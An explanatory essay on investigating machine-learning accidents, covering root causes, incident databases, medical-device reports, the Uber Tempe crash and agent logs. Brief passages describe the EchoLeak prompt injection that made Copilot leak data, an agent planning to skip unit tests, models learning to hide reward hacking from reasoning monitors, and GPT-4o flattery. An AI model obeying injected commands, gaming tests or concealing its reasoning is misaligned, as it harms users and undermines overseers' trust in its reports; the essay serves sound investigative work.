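# Diagnosing machine-learning accidents: records of failures in use and evidence from development

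## What an investigator of a machine-learning accident has to explain

A machine-learning accident is an event in which a learned system's behaviour causes or contributes to unintended harm. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. Engineers write a program that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs match the training data, and those numbers then determine what the system does. Such systems analyse X-rays and steer cars, and those called language models write text and operate other software. When one causes harm, investigators can study how it failed in use, how its developers built it, or both.

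Suppose a car has a camera and a vision model that is meant to draw a box around every pedestrian. The model finds nearly everyone by day but misses some people at dusk, and one evening the car hits a man crossing the road. An investigator could give several causes. The model drew no box around him. The light was poor. The developers had collected few pictures taken at dusk, and the people who labelled those pictures had skipped the dimmest figures. The engineers had shrunk every image, so a distant person covered only a few pixels. A manager had set a launch date that left no time for evening tests. All of these can be true at once, and each points to a different repair.

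### Accidents, incidents and causes

Investigators in older fields have terms for sorting such a list. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003), a slide presentation, defines a proximate cause as an event or condition that directly produced the undesired outcome and whose removal would have prevented it. In the example this is the missing box. A root cause is an earlier factor that contributed to or created the proximate cause, and changing it would also have prevented the outcome. The presentation illustrates the difference with a blown fuse. Replacing the fuse deals with the proximate cause, and repairing the short circuit that blew it deals with an intermediate cause. But if the wiring decayed because nobody had budgeted for maintenance, that is the root cause, and other fuses will keep blowing until it is corrected.

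For a learned system, a workable definition of the root cause is the earliest factor in the causal chain that someone could have changed to prevent the failure. A sunset, for example, cannot be a root cause because nobody could have changed it. An accident can have more than one root cause because several causal chains can meet in it, and NASA expects more than one in the typical case.

A contributing factor has a weaker link to the outcome than a cause does. NASA's procedural requirements for mishaps (2017) define it as a factor that may have helped to bring about the outcome but whose removal alone would not have prevented it. In international civil aviation, a contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the international federation of airline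 pilots' associations (IFALPA), quotes this definition.

That second definition suits learned systems well, because many of their faults are errors made too often. More dusk pictures would probably have lowered the share of people whom the model misses in poor light. It is harder to tell whether the improved model would have found this man on this evening. Sometimes engineers can find out only by counterfactual retraining, in which they train the model again with one factor changed and see whether the failure disappears. IFALPA wants investigators to drop the word "cause" from final reports because, it argues, readers take it for blame and ignore the rest. That worry is reasonable, but a developer choosing a repair still needs to know which changes would have prevented the failure and which would only have made it less likely.

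"Incident" is a broader term than "accident", but organisations define it differently. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* limits "AI incident" to events that lead to actual harm, including violations of human rights and disruption of critical infrastructure. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". NASA uses "incident" for both mishaps and close calls. The OECD's definition also covers harm from the deliberate use of a system, so a fraud planned with a chatbot can be an incident without being an accident.

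### Where the search for causes stops

The shortage of dusk pictures has its own causes. Perhaps the test cars drove only during office hours because the budget paid for one shift, and it paid for only one because a competitor had announced a launch. This chain of causes has no natural end. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen concluded that anyone who identifies causes after an accident depends on "a pragmatic stop-rule", meaning that the investigator decides where the analysis ends.

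Investigators usually decide to stop tracing causes when they reach one they can remedy. *Assessment And Reporting Guidance*, a nuclear-industry text on root-cause analysis, defines the root cause as "the stopping point", where corrective action will keep the problem from recurring. NASA's presentation tells analysts to keep asking "why" until they reach the organisational factors behind the system, a problem that neither the agency nor its contractors can correct, or the end of the data. In the last case, the analyst may not have found a root cause at all. Where evidence is missing, NASA allows the analyst to call a cause "probable" if more evidence supports it than contradicts it.

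People who can apply different remedies stop tracing an accident's causes at different points, even if they agree on all the facts. A fleet operator who can only ban evening driving will stop at the poor light. The data team will stop at the pictures, and a regulator may go on to the launch date. Readers can better judge a claim that an investigation "found the root cause" by checking what the investigators could change and which records they had.

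### From data to deployment

Developers build a learned system in stages. A fault can enter at any stage, and the record that would reveal it depends on where it entered.

The first stage is data collection. If the test cars drove mostly around midday, the pictures misrepresent the conditions in which the car will run. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (2019), an early attempt to list what a forensic examiner should look for in such systems, includes unrepresentative samples and deliberate manipulation among the faults of this stage. Poisoned data are training examples that someone has inserted or altered to make the model fail. To investigate either fault, the examiner needs the data provenance, which is the record of where each part of a dataset came from, who or what produced and labelled it, and how anyone altered it afterwards. For the pedestrian model, knowing when the camera took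 each picture might be enough.

The next step is labelling, in which people or programs mark the right answer on each example. If annotators skip the dimmest figures in pictures, those people are treated as background, and the model learns to do the same. An investigator would compare the written labelling instructions with the annotators' entries.

The engineers also choose an architecture, which is the model's fixed structure, as distinct from the values it learns in training. It includes the layers and their connections, the resolution of the input images and, in a language model, the attention pattern, which determines which parts of a text the model can use when it processes another part. An input resolution too low to detect distant pedestrians is a fault in the architecture. The configuration file records the resolution, and the design notes, if anyone kept them, give the reason for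 it.

The investigator next has to explain the training procedure, which consists of the objective (the score that training is meant to improve), the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's numbers), the settings and the order of stages. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* warns that some regularisation techniques, which keep a model from fitting its examples too closely, may leave it brittle when conditions in use differ from those in training. The evidence includes the training script with its settings and logs, the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the data).

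A vision model may be complete at this point, but a language model goes on to post-training, where examples, preferences or rewards further shape its behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a failure that apparently arose during post-training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter its users. The company suspected that several changes, including a new way of using user feedback, may have caused the problem in combination, although each had looked beneficial on its own. To test that suspicion, an investigator would want the change log, the reward signals and the test results for the changes, both separately and combined.

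Developers then surround the model with text and code. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer supplies at every use. In May 2025, as Ezell and colleagues also relate, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. An investigator can look for such a change in the prompt's version history. Scaffolding is the code that assembles a model's inputs and carries its outputs to other programs. The car has similar code, which discards detections below some level of confidence. If that threshold is too high, the model may have detected the man and the code may have discarded the detection. To find out, an investigator needs a log of the model's raw output before any filtering, because a log of final decisions would not include discarded detections.

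The last stage is deployment, when the system operates in conditions that its developers did not choose. A garage might fit a replacement camera that performs worse in low light. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on the safety of robots and other physical AI systems, recommends logging the hardware configuration, model version, observations, proposed and executed actions, and human interventions and their timing. An investigator could use such a log to connect the misses to the new camera.

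### Why there is seldom a faulty line of code

When a payroll program pays the wrong sum, a programmer can step through its instructions to find the wrong one. An engineer can't find the pedestrian model's fault this way, because the model performs the same arithmetic on every picture, whether taken at noon or at dusk, and the code for that arithmetic may be correct. The fault is in the fitted numbers, often millions of them, and is usually spread over so many that the engineer can't pick out one and correct it.

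*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) attributes a failure to an insufficiency in the model that is uncovered by a certain kind of input, the triggering condition. The insufficiency may come from limits in the training data or from the architecture. If a model fails at dusk, dusk is the triggering condition. Identifying it establishes when the model fails, but not which of the two sources made the model weak there. People used to ordinary software can miss this. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that developers and lawyers frequently mapped failures of learned systems onto familiar attacks such as data theft.

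Faulty lines of code do exist, though, mostly in the programs that prepare the data. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), engineering teams describe tracing failures to filters that excluded too much data and to incorrect conditions in joins, the operations that combine tables. These errors often went unnoticed for long periods. A filter that dropped dark frames as "low quality" would be this type of fault. Someone reading the script could find it in minutes, but the finished model contains no copy of the script, only numbers fitted to data with few evening frames.

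### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups. Their scheme is for AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks, though parts of it fit other learned systems.

System factors are problems in an agent's development and in whatever stays the same from one use to the next. The four kinds are problems with training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use and concern how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it received. Cognitive errors are flaws in the agent's resulting behaviour, grouped by function into observation, understanding, decision-making and the execution of actions. A coding agent adding card payments to a website might make an error of observation by overlooking an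 existing component and building a duplicate. It might make an error of understanding by missing that a subscription requires repeated billing. Deciding to build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists would be an error of decision-making, and carrying out a sound plan without any error handling would be an error of execution. Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of the harm, and they arise from system and contextual factors. The term describes visible behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

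Under this scheme, the missed pedestrian is an error of observation, the dusk is a contextual factor and the sparse data are a system factor. The low image resolution fits less well because architecture is not among the four kinds of system factor. Ezell and colleagues mention only that a fuller list could include it. The categories can also overlap. A reward function, for example, is part of the system but also encodes the goal of the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to put such a factor in whichever category best helps them find a repair.

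The scheme yields hypotheses, and testing them takes information. Ezell and colleagues set out which information bears on which group, here in condensed form:

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts; outside material such as web pages | no | yes | no |
| Logs of scaffolding components | yes | no | no |
| Reasoning traces | yes | yes | yes |
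| Responses and actions; timestamps and identifiers | yes | yes | yes |
| System documentation, change logs and artefacts | yes | no | no |
| Version, seed and other settings; access to the model (mainly for reconstruction) | yes | yes | yes |
| Information about tools: version, permissions, state, errors | no | yes | no |

No row in the table bears on cognitive errors alone. An investigator has to infer them from records that also bear on the system and its context, which is one reason to rebuild the incident and run it again with the same version and settings. Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts, seem to be the richest source in the table because they bear on all three groups. The paper cautions that this text does not always match the process that produced the action.

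### Evidence from use and evidence from development

Some of this information comes from running the system, and some from building it. Operational failure data are all the records of a system's failures in use, including incident reports, inputs and outputs, sensor or activity logs, and user complaints. Development-stage evidence is the records and artefacts of building the system, including the data and their history, training code and settings, logs, checkpoints, reward signals, test results and design decisions.

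Outsiders usually have only a small part of the records of a failure in use and almost none of the evidence from development. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) classified publicly reported cases from the AI Incident Database. They found that a system's goal is nearly always known and its methods can be known in many cases, but experts have to infer the technical cause. These inferences can be coarse. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, the method attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". Fuller records could make that finding more specific, for instance by showing whether the instructions to human raters had skewed the feedback.

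They met the same limit when they applied their scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot's language model give away confidential data without any action by the user. From public information, they could tell that the scaffolding had neither filtered out the malicious input nor caught the harmful output, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's requests or had recognised them and complied anyway. They wrote that to diagnose the failure properly, investigators would need the activity logs and reasoning traces, which are operational data, and the documentation and change logs of Copilot's defences, which come from development.

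The same division applies to the dusk accident. Video from the car and a log of the model's output can establish that the light was failing and that the model drew no box. They cannot show whether too few pictures, skipped labels or shrunken images caused the miss, because any of the three could result in the same missing box. To distinguish between them, the investigator needs the dataset, the labelling instructions and the configuration file. Even these may leave several possible causes, and the remaining option is then to experiment on the model itself, using counterfactual retraining or training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output.

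## What records of failures in use can and cannot show

Records of a failure in use range from a newspaper paragraph to a full transcript of what an AI agent read, wrote and did. For the dusk accident, a news story would mention a self-driving car, a dead pedestrian and the time of day. A regulator's form might add the model of the car and a code for the type of fault. The car's own log would show that the model drew no box and when this happened. These records narrow the search for a cause by very different amounts.

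### Press reports and incident databases

Public databases built from news stories hold the least detailed records. The AI Incident Database, one of the main ones, has more than 750 incidents based on over 3,000 outside reports, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The editors accept any alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is implicated, so an entry starts out as an allegation.

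Journalists and volunteers determine which incidents enter the database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that newspapers favour surprising or controversial events and may cover some harmed groups more than others. Only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the press reach the database, and nearly all of those come from English-language media. The number of articles attached to an incident is a poor guide to how much attention it got, because a single prolific submitter often supplies most of them. One submitter described stopping the search when new articles added nothing new or time ran out.

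Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a collection of incident reports, because the number of deployed systems is unknown and some incidents go unreported (*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, 2025). If a database lists forty crashes for one car maker and ten for another, the first may have worse software, four times as many cars on the road, or more reporters living near its test routes.

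Many entries are not accidents. MIT's *Incident overview*, which classifies the database's entries with a language-model pipeline, tags about half of them as intentionally caused. It classes only 2% as pre-deployment, but that figure seems to reflect when the trouble surfaced, so it does not show that 98% of the underlying faults were introduced after release.

The taxonomy of Pittaras and McGregor, known as GMF for goals, methods and failures, is the most direct attempt to identify causes from this material. An annotator reads the articles on an incident and first decides what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition, which is usually clear from the articles. The annotator then looks up which methods were used in earlier incidents with the same goal, and picks the likely methods for the new case using that list, the articles and some expert knowledge. Next, the annotator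 searches for incidents with similar methods to help choose the technical causes of the failure, such as concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes after training. The annotator attaches the relevant passage and a comment to each label, and marks it "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is only more likely than not.

"Known" therefore describes the annotator's degree of confidence and does not imply that anyone inspected the system. Old labels also help to choose new ones, so an early wrong guess could spread to similar cases. The attached comments offer some protection, because a later editor can see why a label is there and change it.

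Pittaras and McGregor tried the scheme on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, and marked 48.68% of the labels "known". That share covers goals, methods and causes together, and they give no separate figure for causes. An average incident had 1.20 goal labels, 2.43 method labels and 3.78 failure-cause labels. If every goal label was "known", which is close to what they describe, then only about 39% of the method and cause labels were. Methods are easier to find out than causes, so the share for causes was probably below 39%.

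The database has grown since then, and the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the five commonest failure causes under each degree of confidence:

| Marked "known" | Incidents | Marked "potential" | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
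| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

The left-hand column is weaker evidence that outsiders know the causes of failures than it first appears, because some of its labels say little about cause. A generalization failure is a model doing badly on cases unlike its training examples, which is close to saying that it failed in use, and a misinformation generation hazard is a kind of harm. The labels a developer could act on, such as "limited dataset", "incomplete data attribute capture" (roughly, that the data left out something relevant) and "underfitting" (that the model had not learned even its training data well), appear only on the right. Distributional bias is the exception, with more "known" labels than "potential" ones. This pattern is consistent with the idea that confidence falls as a label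 gets closer to how developers built the system, but counts of only the top five labels on each side are not enough to establish it. *Bridging the Data Gap* has a similar problem, since its picture of the most common "causes of failures" features bias, inaccuracy and prediction errors, and at least the last two describe the failure itself.

Most incidents have no such labels. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 with GMF classifications, about a quarter of the database. They also describe crashes of the same car model that had different causes. In one, the car braked unexpectedly on a highway, and in another it misidentified a stop sign. Reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell such crashes apart, so investigators and editors group them, even though engineers would have to repair two separate faults.

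Investigators can still use a press-based database to establish that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory and recurs across products. They can also use similar cases in it to list possible causes.

### Regulators' report forms

A regulator can use a report form to ask the same questions about every failure. Medical regulators have used such forms for decades. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain failures of medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

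Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, collected the reports for devices with machine-learning functions from 2010 to 2023. They linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices. Two products account for 594 of the reports, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose meter that works with a phone app. They decline to call either product unsafe, because nobody knows how often people used them and the makers may have been more diligent about reporting.

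The forms were often half empty, and more so than those for medical devices in general:

| Field on the form | Missing, AI devices | Missing, all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because the paper's counts of blank and "no information" entries in that field add up to 610 of 943, or 65%. The blanks matter more for a machine-learning system than for a hip implant. Such a system can do well on the patients it was trained on and badly on others, and an investigator who doesn't know which hospital sent the report can't check whether that hospital's patients differed from those in the training data. Manufacturers could not always fill the gaps afterwards. In one case, the maker of the glucose meter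 noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

The boxes that people did fill in could mislead. Two of the 943 reports gave "death" as the event type, but both written descriptions indicated that the device had nothing to do with the death. Another report, filed as an injury, described a patient who had serious chest pain after a heart analysis came back negative. The company then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. Several "malfunctions" of the glucose meter turned out to be user errors; in one case, the person had used expired test strips.

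Those examples also show the forms at their most useful, because the free-text descriptions let someone rule out the model as the cause without access to its training data. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a similar but wider study of 266 safety events from MAUDE. Of these, 82% involved problems acquiring the data that the AI needed, and 11% involved device problems, which include faulty algorithms. Human factors made up a larger share of the events in which patients were harmed. A hospital that read only about biased training sets might spend money on the wrong problem. The figures may overstate the share of data-acquisition problems, though, because staff can notice a blurred scan more easily than a plausible wrong answer.

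Failure reports often contain too little information to tell whether the AI played a part. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covered 429 reports about devices with AI functions. The reviewers judged 108 to be potentially related to the AI, and another 148, or 34.5%, had too little information to say. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of recalls, sorted MAUDE reports using an international coding scheme with 27 top-level device problems. One of these covers both ordinary software and AI systems, so the top-level category does not distinguish a coding error from a badly trained model.

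Some failures never produce a report because no single patient can reveal them. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction may still be correct, since it also implied a 20% chance of health. But if the device gives the same prediction for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, because about 80 should have had it. The evidence of this failure exists only in the pooled results, which a form for individual events has no place to record.

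Dates on reports can still point to a possible problem. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a news investigation, looked at a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker added machine learning in 2021. In the roughly three years the system had been on the market before that, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. An increase that large is a good reason to investigate the new software, but it doesn't establish that the software was at fault. Surgeons may also have used the system more often, or become more willing to report problems once they knew it contained AI.

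### Vehicle logs and the Tempe crash

A machine's record of its own sensor readings and decisions is much more useful to an investigator than a witness's summary. The best-known example for a learned system is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle hit Herzberg as she walked across a road outside a crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

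The vehicle's data showed that its sensors had detected Herzberg, so the crash could not be explained simply by darkness, although anyone who knew only those basic facts would suspect it. The radar picked her up about 5.6 seconds before the impact, before she entered the car's lane, as Fortune (2019) reported from the NTSB's findings. The system first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times, and never predicted that she would cross its path. The failure came after detection, when the software had to identify her and predict where she was going.

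The log could not show why the prediction failed, so the investigators needed to know how Uber had designed the system. They found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The log could have no entry for a feature that was never built, so an analyst who saw only the recorded outputs might have concluded that the system was designed to account for people crossing mid-block but made a wrong prediction about this one.

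The last second before the crash is another instance. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called action suppression, which Uber's engineers had added because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When the system planned an emergency manoeuvre, the feature held back the braking for a full second, alerted the operator and handed over control. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off whenever the computer was driving, and the operator braked only after the impact. In the data, the car appears to recognise an emergency and do nothing, which could equally be a software crash or a brake fault. The design shows that the delay was a deliberate trade-off.

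The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed weaknesses in Uber's risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. None of these is a fault in a trained model, so an investigation limited to the classifier would have missed most of what the NTSB thought worth correcting.

Uber also told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If that is right, changes within Uber's power would have prevented her death. But this is the company's account of its own product, and the comparison can't show which change would have saved her, because Uber had changed the system extensively. Nor does it explain why the original classifier kept switching labels. The training data may have included too few people pushing bicycles at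 night, the labelling rules may have treated them inconsistently, or the software may have combined its sensor data incorrectly. As with the dusk accident, only evidence from development could show which explanation is right.

### Monitoring a running service

Many failures are less obvious than crashes, so a company that runs a model as a service watches it continuously. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of automatic checks. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs in real time, and slower, more thorough classifiers then check what the filters flagged. Periodic reviews of pooled logs look for patterns that the real-time checks could not catch.

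People still find a large share of the failures. Yan and colleagues (2025) studied production incidents in generative-AI cloud services and found that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of them, which Sidhu and colleagues cite as a sign of gaps in automated coverage. Monitors caught the rest, a respectable share given how little work they require once running. Both shares count only incidents that were detected. Sidhu and colleagues add that harms spread thinly over many people may be invisible to the provider, so that detection depends entirely on reports from those affected. Making monitors more sensitive also creates more work for staff, who have to check every alert.

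Engineers who run such systems describe the same problem in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study. One complained of bugs that escape both tests and production systems "and just silently cause errors". The service keeps running but gives worse answers. Another engineer said that one such bug would have been found only if somebody had read the code out of curiosity.

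Once a failure is visible, monitoring data can often show when it began and where it is. One symptom several interviewees mentioned was a large gap between a model's accuracy in offline tests and its accuracy in production immediately after deployment. That gap points to a difference between the test and live environments, while a drop that starts later points to something that changed on the day it began, perhaps a new release or a new data source.

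To locate a failure, the interviewees also "sliced and diced" their data, splitting the errors into groups and looking for what the bad cases had in common. The operator of the pedestrian model could do this with its missed detections. If the misses are equally common in every car, the likely cause is the model or its shared software. If nearly all of them come from cars that one garage serviced, the engineers should check the garage's replacement cameras before collecting new training pictures. Studying the training set would not reveal this kind of fault, because it lies outside the model.

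The method works only when there are many errors to examine. One interviewee looked into the bug queue only after seeing systematic mistakes for many customers, which is a sensible use of an engineer's time but leaves rare failures unexamined. Different bugs often had similar symptoms, so knowing when and where accuracy fell did not always lead quickly to the cause, and interviewees could spend a long time on a single diagnosis.

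### Activity logs of AI agents

The most detailed records of systems in use come from AI agents, because an agent's work consists largely of text that a developer can save. Ezell and colleagues define a complete activity log as one that holds every input and output of the agent, with separate logs for each piece of scaffolding and for every other model in the system, such as a model that checks the agent's answers.

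An investigator needs separate logs for each component to tell which one failed. Suppose a coding agent leaves a bug unfixed. The transcript of its answers might suggest that the model is a poor programmer. But the scaffolding log may show that the terminal produced an error message and the code between the terminal and the model dropped it. The model never received the message, so training it further on debugging would not help.

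Logs can also reveal causes outside the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-service agent looks up a customer's past orders and gives advice based on them. The advice is usually good but sometimes oddly generic. A customer who complained could report only the bad advice, but someone with the logs could compare good and bad sessions. They could then find that a limit on the number of requests had blocked the order history in the bad sessions, and fix the problem by raising the limit.

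An investigator with a full log can also rerun the incident with one thing removed, such as a suspicious email, and see whether the bad behaviour disappears. This usually takes repeated runs, because agents don't always behave identically on identical inputs. Rerunning can identify what in the context set off the failure, but not what in training made the model susceptible, because the trained model is the same in every run.

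EchoLeak, a vulnerability found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows how little outsiders can learn about a failure when the logs are private. Researchers reported the flaw, Microsoft addressed it, and public advisories described what an attacker could achieve but left out the details that would explain how and why the agent complied. The design of Copilot's defences is not public either, and Ezell and colleagues judged that its limitations "cannot be fully determined". The kinds of email that would trigger the failure were also poorly characterised. If outsiders don't know whether the filter had a narrow hole or the model generally follows commands it finds in documents, they can't judge whether the patch is adequate or how much risk is left. A better filter would be enough to fix a narrow hole, but a model that generally follows such commands will probably follow the next cleverly worded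 one.

Even an insider's log can be incomplete. If a browser agent's log consists of screenshots, it may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Paeth and colleagues point out that the original developer may not know a system's exact configuration after customers adapt it or connect it to other software. Logs can also fail to record the relevant quantity, and someone can corrupt or destroy them. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect missing facts even where the law requires companies to report.

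### Written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning traces need separate treatment because they appear to give a system's own reasons for misbehaving. In one case that Ezell and colleagues cite, an OpenAI agent under evaluation set out in its trace a strategy for cheating by skipping the unit tests, the small automatic checks that its code was supposed to pass. A log of actions alone would have shown that the tests did not run, which could have been an oversight or a technical fault. The trace made a deliberate shortcut by far the most likely explanation, which suggested a different repair, starting with a look at what the training had rewarded.

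Traces can also reveal an ordinary misunderstanding, such as a false assumption near the start from which every later step follows reasonably. The public record of the EchoLeak case fits two readings, and a trace could support one of them by showing whether the model treated the hidden text as a request from the user or noted that it came from a stranger and went ahead anyway.

But the model generates the trace in the same way as its answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the steps it writes are the ones that determined the result. Ezell and colleagues base their caution about traces on work by Turpin and others (2023). A user might mention in passing which answer they expect, and the model might give that answer with a plausible argument that never refers to the hint. If the model chose the answer because the user expected it, an investigator who took the argument as the cause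 would be wrong, even if the argument was sound.

Traces are better at suggesting causes than at ruling them out, because the model may not have written down what mattered. If a trace contains an explicit plan to skip the tests and the model then skips them, that is strong evidence that it did so deliberately. The absence of a written plan is only weak evidence that the model had none. If the session can be rerun, an investigator can remove a hint from the prompt and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the hint mattered, regardless of what the trace contained.

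How much a reasoning trace reveals also depends on how the developer trained the model. Baker and colleagues (2025), whose results Ezell and colleagues summarise, found that when strong training pressure penalised models for reasoning about reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), the models could learn to hide this behaviour. A trace that shows no reward hacking is therefore much weaker evidence that the model behaved well if it was trained this way than if the developer put no training pressure on its reasoning. The traces may be identical in both cases, so an investigator has to ask the developer what the training rewarded.

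## Why one failure fits many causes

Two language models can write the same reasoning trace after different training, and the same holds for any output of any learned system. A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Let D stand for the training data, A for the architecture, P for the training procedure and s for the seed. Training, written T, turns these four into the model's fitted numbers, θ:

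θ = T(D, A, P, s)

In use, A and θ determine which output y the model gives for an input x. An investigator of failures has some pairs of x and y, perhaps a few thousand pictures with the boxes that the model drew on them, and wants to find out which of D, A, P and s went wrong. Many combinations of the four produce models that give the same outputs on those pictures, even if they would differ on others. The fault may also lie outside the formula. For example, if a garage fits a poorer camera, x changes but θ does not.

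Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses. For example, someone who knows only that two whole numbers add up to ten can't tell what they are, and hearing the sum again doesn't help. If they also learn that the product is 21, they can work out that the numbers are 3 and 7. Similarly, an investigator usually learns more from a new kind of evidence than from more failures of the kind already on record.

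### The dusk accident in numbers

Suppose an investigator of the dusk accident is considering four possible causes: too few dusk pictures, missing labels on the dimmest figures, too low an input resolution, and a replacement camera that differs from the one used in training. The investigator initially has no reason to prefer any of them, so gives each a probability of 0.25. The numbers in this example are invented.

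The evidence from use is a pattern of missed pedestrians at dusk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each cause's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that cause were true. It then divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to one. If having too few dusk pictures has a starting probability of 0.25 and a 0.8 chance of producing this pattern, its product is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The four products add up to 0.7375, so its revised probability is 0.2 / 0.7375, or about 0.27.

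| Possible cause | At the start | Chance of these failures, given the cause | After the failures | Chance of the audit result, given the cause | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few dusk pictures | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Missing labels | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Low input resolution | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Different camera in use | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

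The failures hardly change the probabilities of the four causes, because each cause would make them likely. Then the developer hands over the training data, and the investigator checks a sample of dusk pictures and finds many pedestrians without labels. That result is very likely if missing labels caused the failures and unlikely otherwise, so the probability of that cause rises from 0.24 to about 0.85.

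How well evidence separates the causes depends on the ratio between the chances in its column. The largest ratio is 0.80 to 0.70, or about 1.14, for the failures and 0.90 to 0.05, or 18, for the audit. Collecting more failures would be a slow substitute for the audit. Even if the investigator had ten batches of misses and could treat each as independent evidence of the same strength, the probability of the leading cause would reach only about 0.49. That cause would be the shortage of pictures, which the audit makes improbable. The batches also wouldn't be independent, because the same trained model produced all of them.

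However, the audit's strength as evidence depends on the 0.05, which assumes that unlabelled pedestrians are rare in datasets whose models fail for other reasons. If half of those datasets had the same gaps, the figure would be 0.5, and the audit would raise the probability that missing labels caused the failure to only about 0.36. An investigator therefore needs to know how common a flaw is in systems that work, and few people have audited enough datasets to know. The example also assumes a single cause, but in practice a shortage of pictures and poor labels could each cause some of the misses.

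### Models that differ only in their seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the seed, one of the four ingredients in the formula, can matter a great deal even though it only fixes random choices. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples similar to the training data that developers kept back for testing. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, but the models may behave very differently once conditions change.

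The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on some of the distorted pictures in the ImageNet-C test set. Models that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina showed the same pattern when the researchers tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The researchers also trained the language model BERT five times, fine-tuned each copy with 20 different seeds, and studied models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. Because the problem affected so many kinds of model, it is unlikely to be specific to image classifiers.

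The retinal result is close to the dusk accident. Two fleets could use the same pedestrian model trained with different seeds, and their garages could fit the same replacement camera. One fleet's cars might then keep detecting people at dusk while the other's did not. An investigator would find that the fleets had the same pictures, labels, resolution and camera, and differed only in the seed, an arbitrary number. It would be odd to call the seed the root cause, since nobody could have known beforehand that it was a bad one. A better candidate is the lack of any training or testing with the new camera. Training with it might have made the model work whatever the seed, and testing with it would have shown which seeds produced models that failed.

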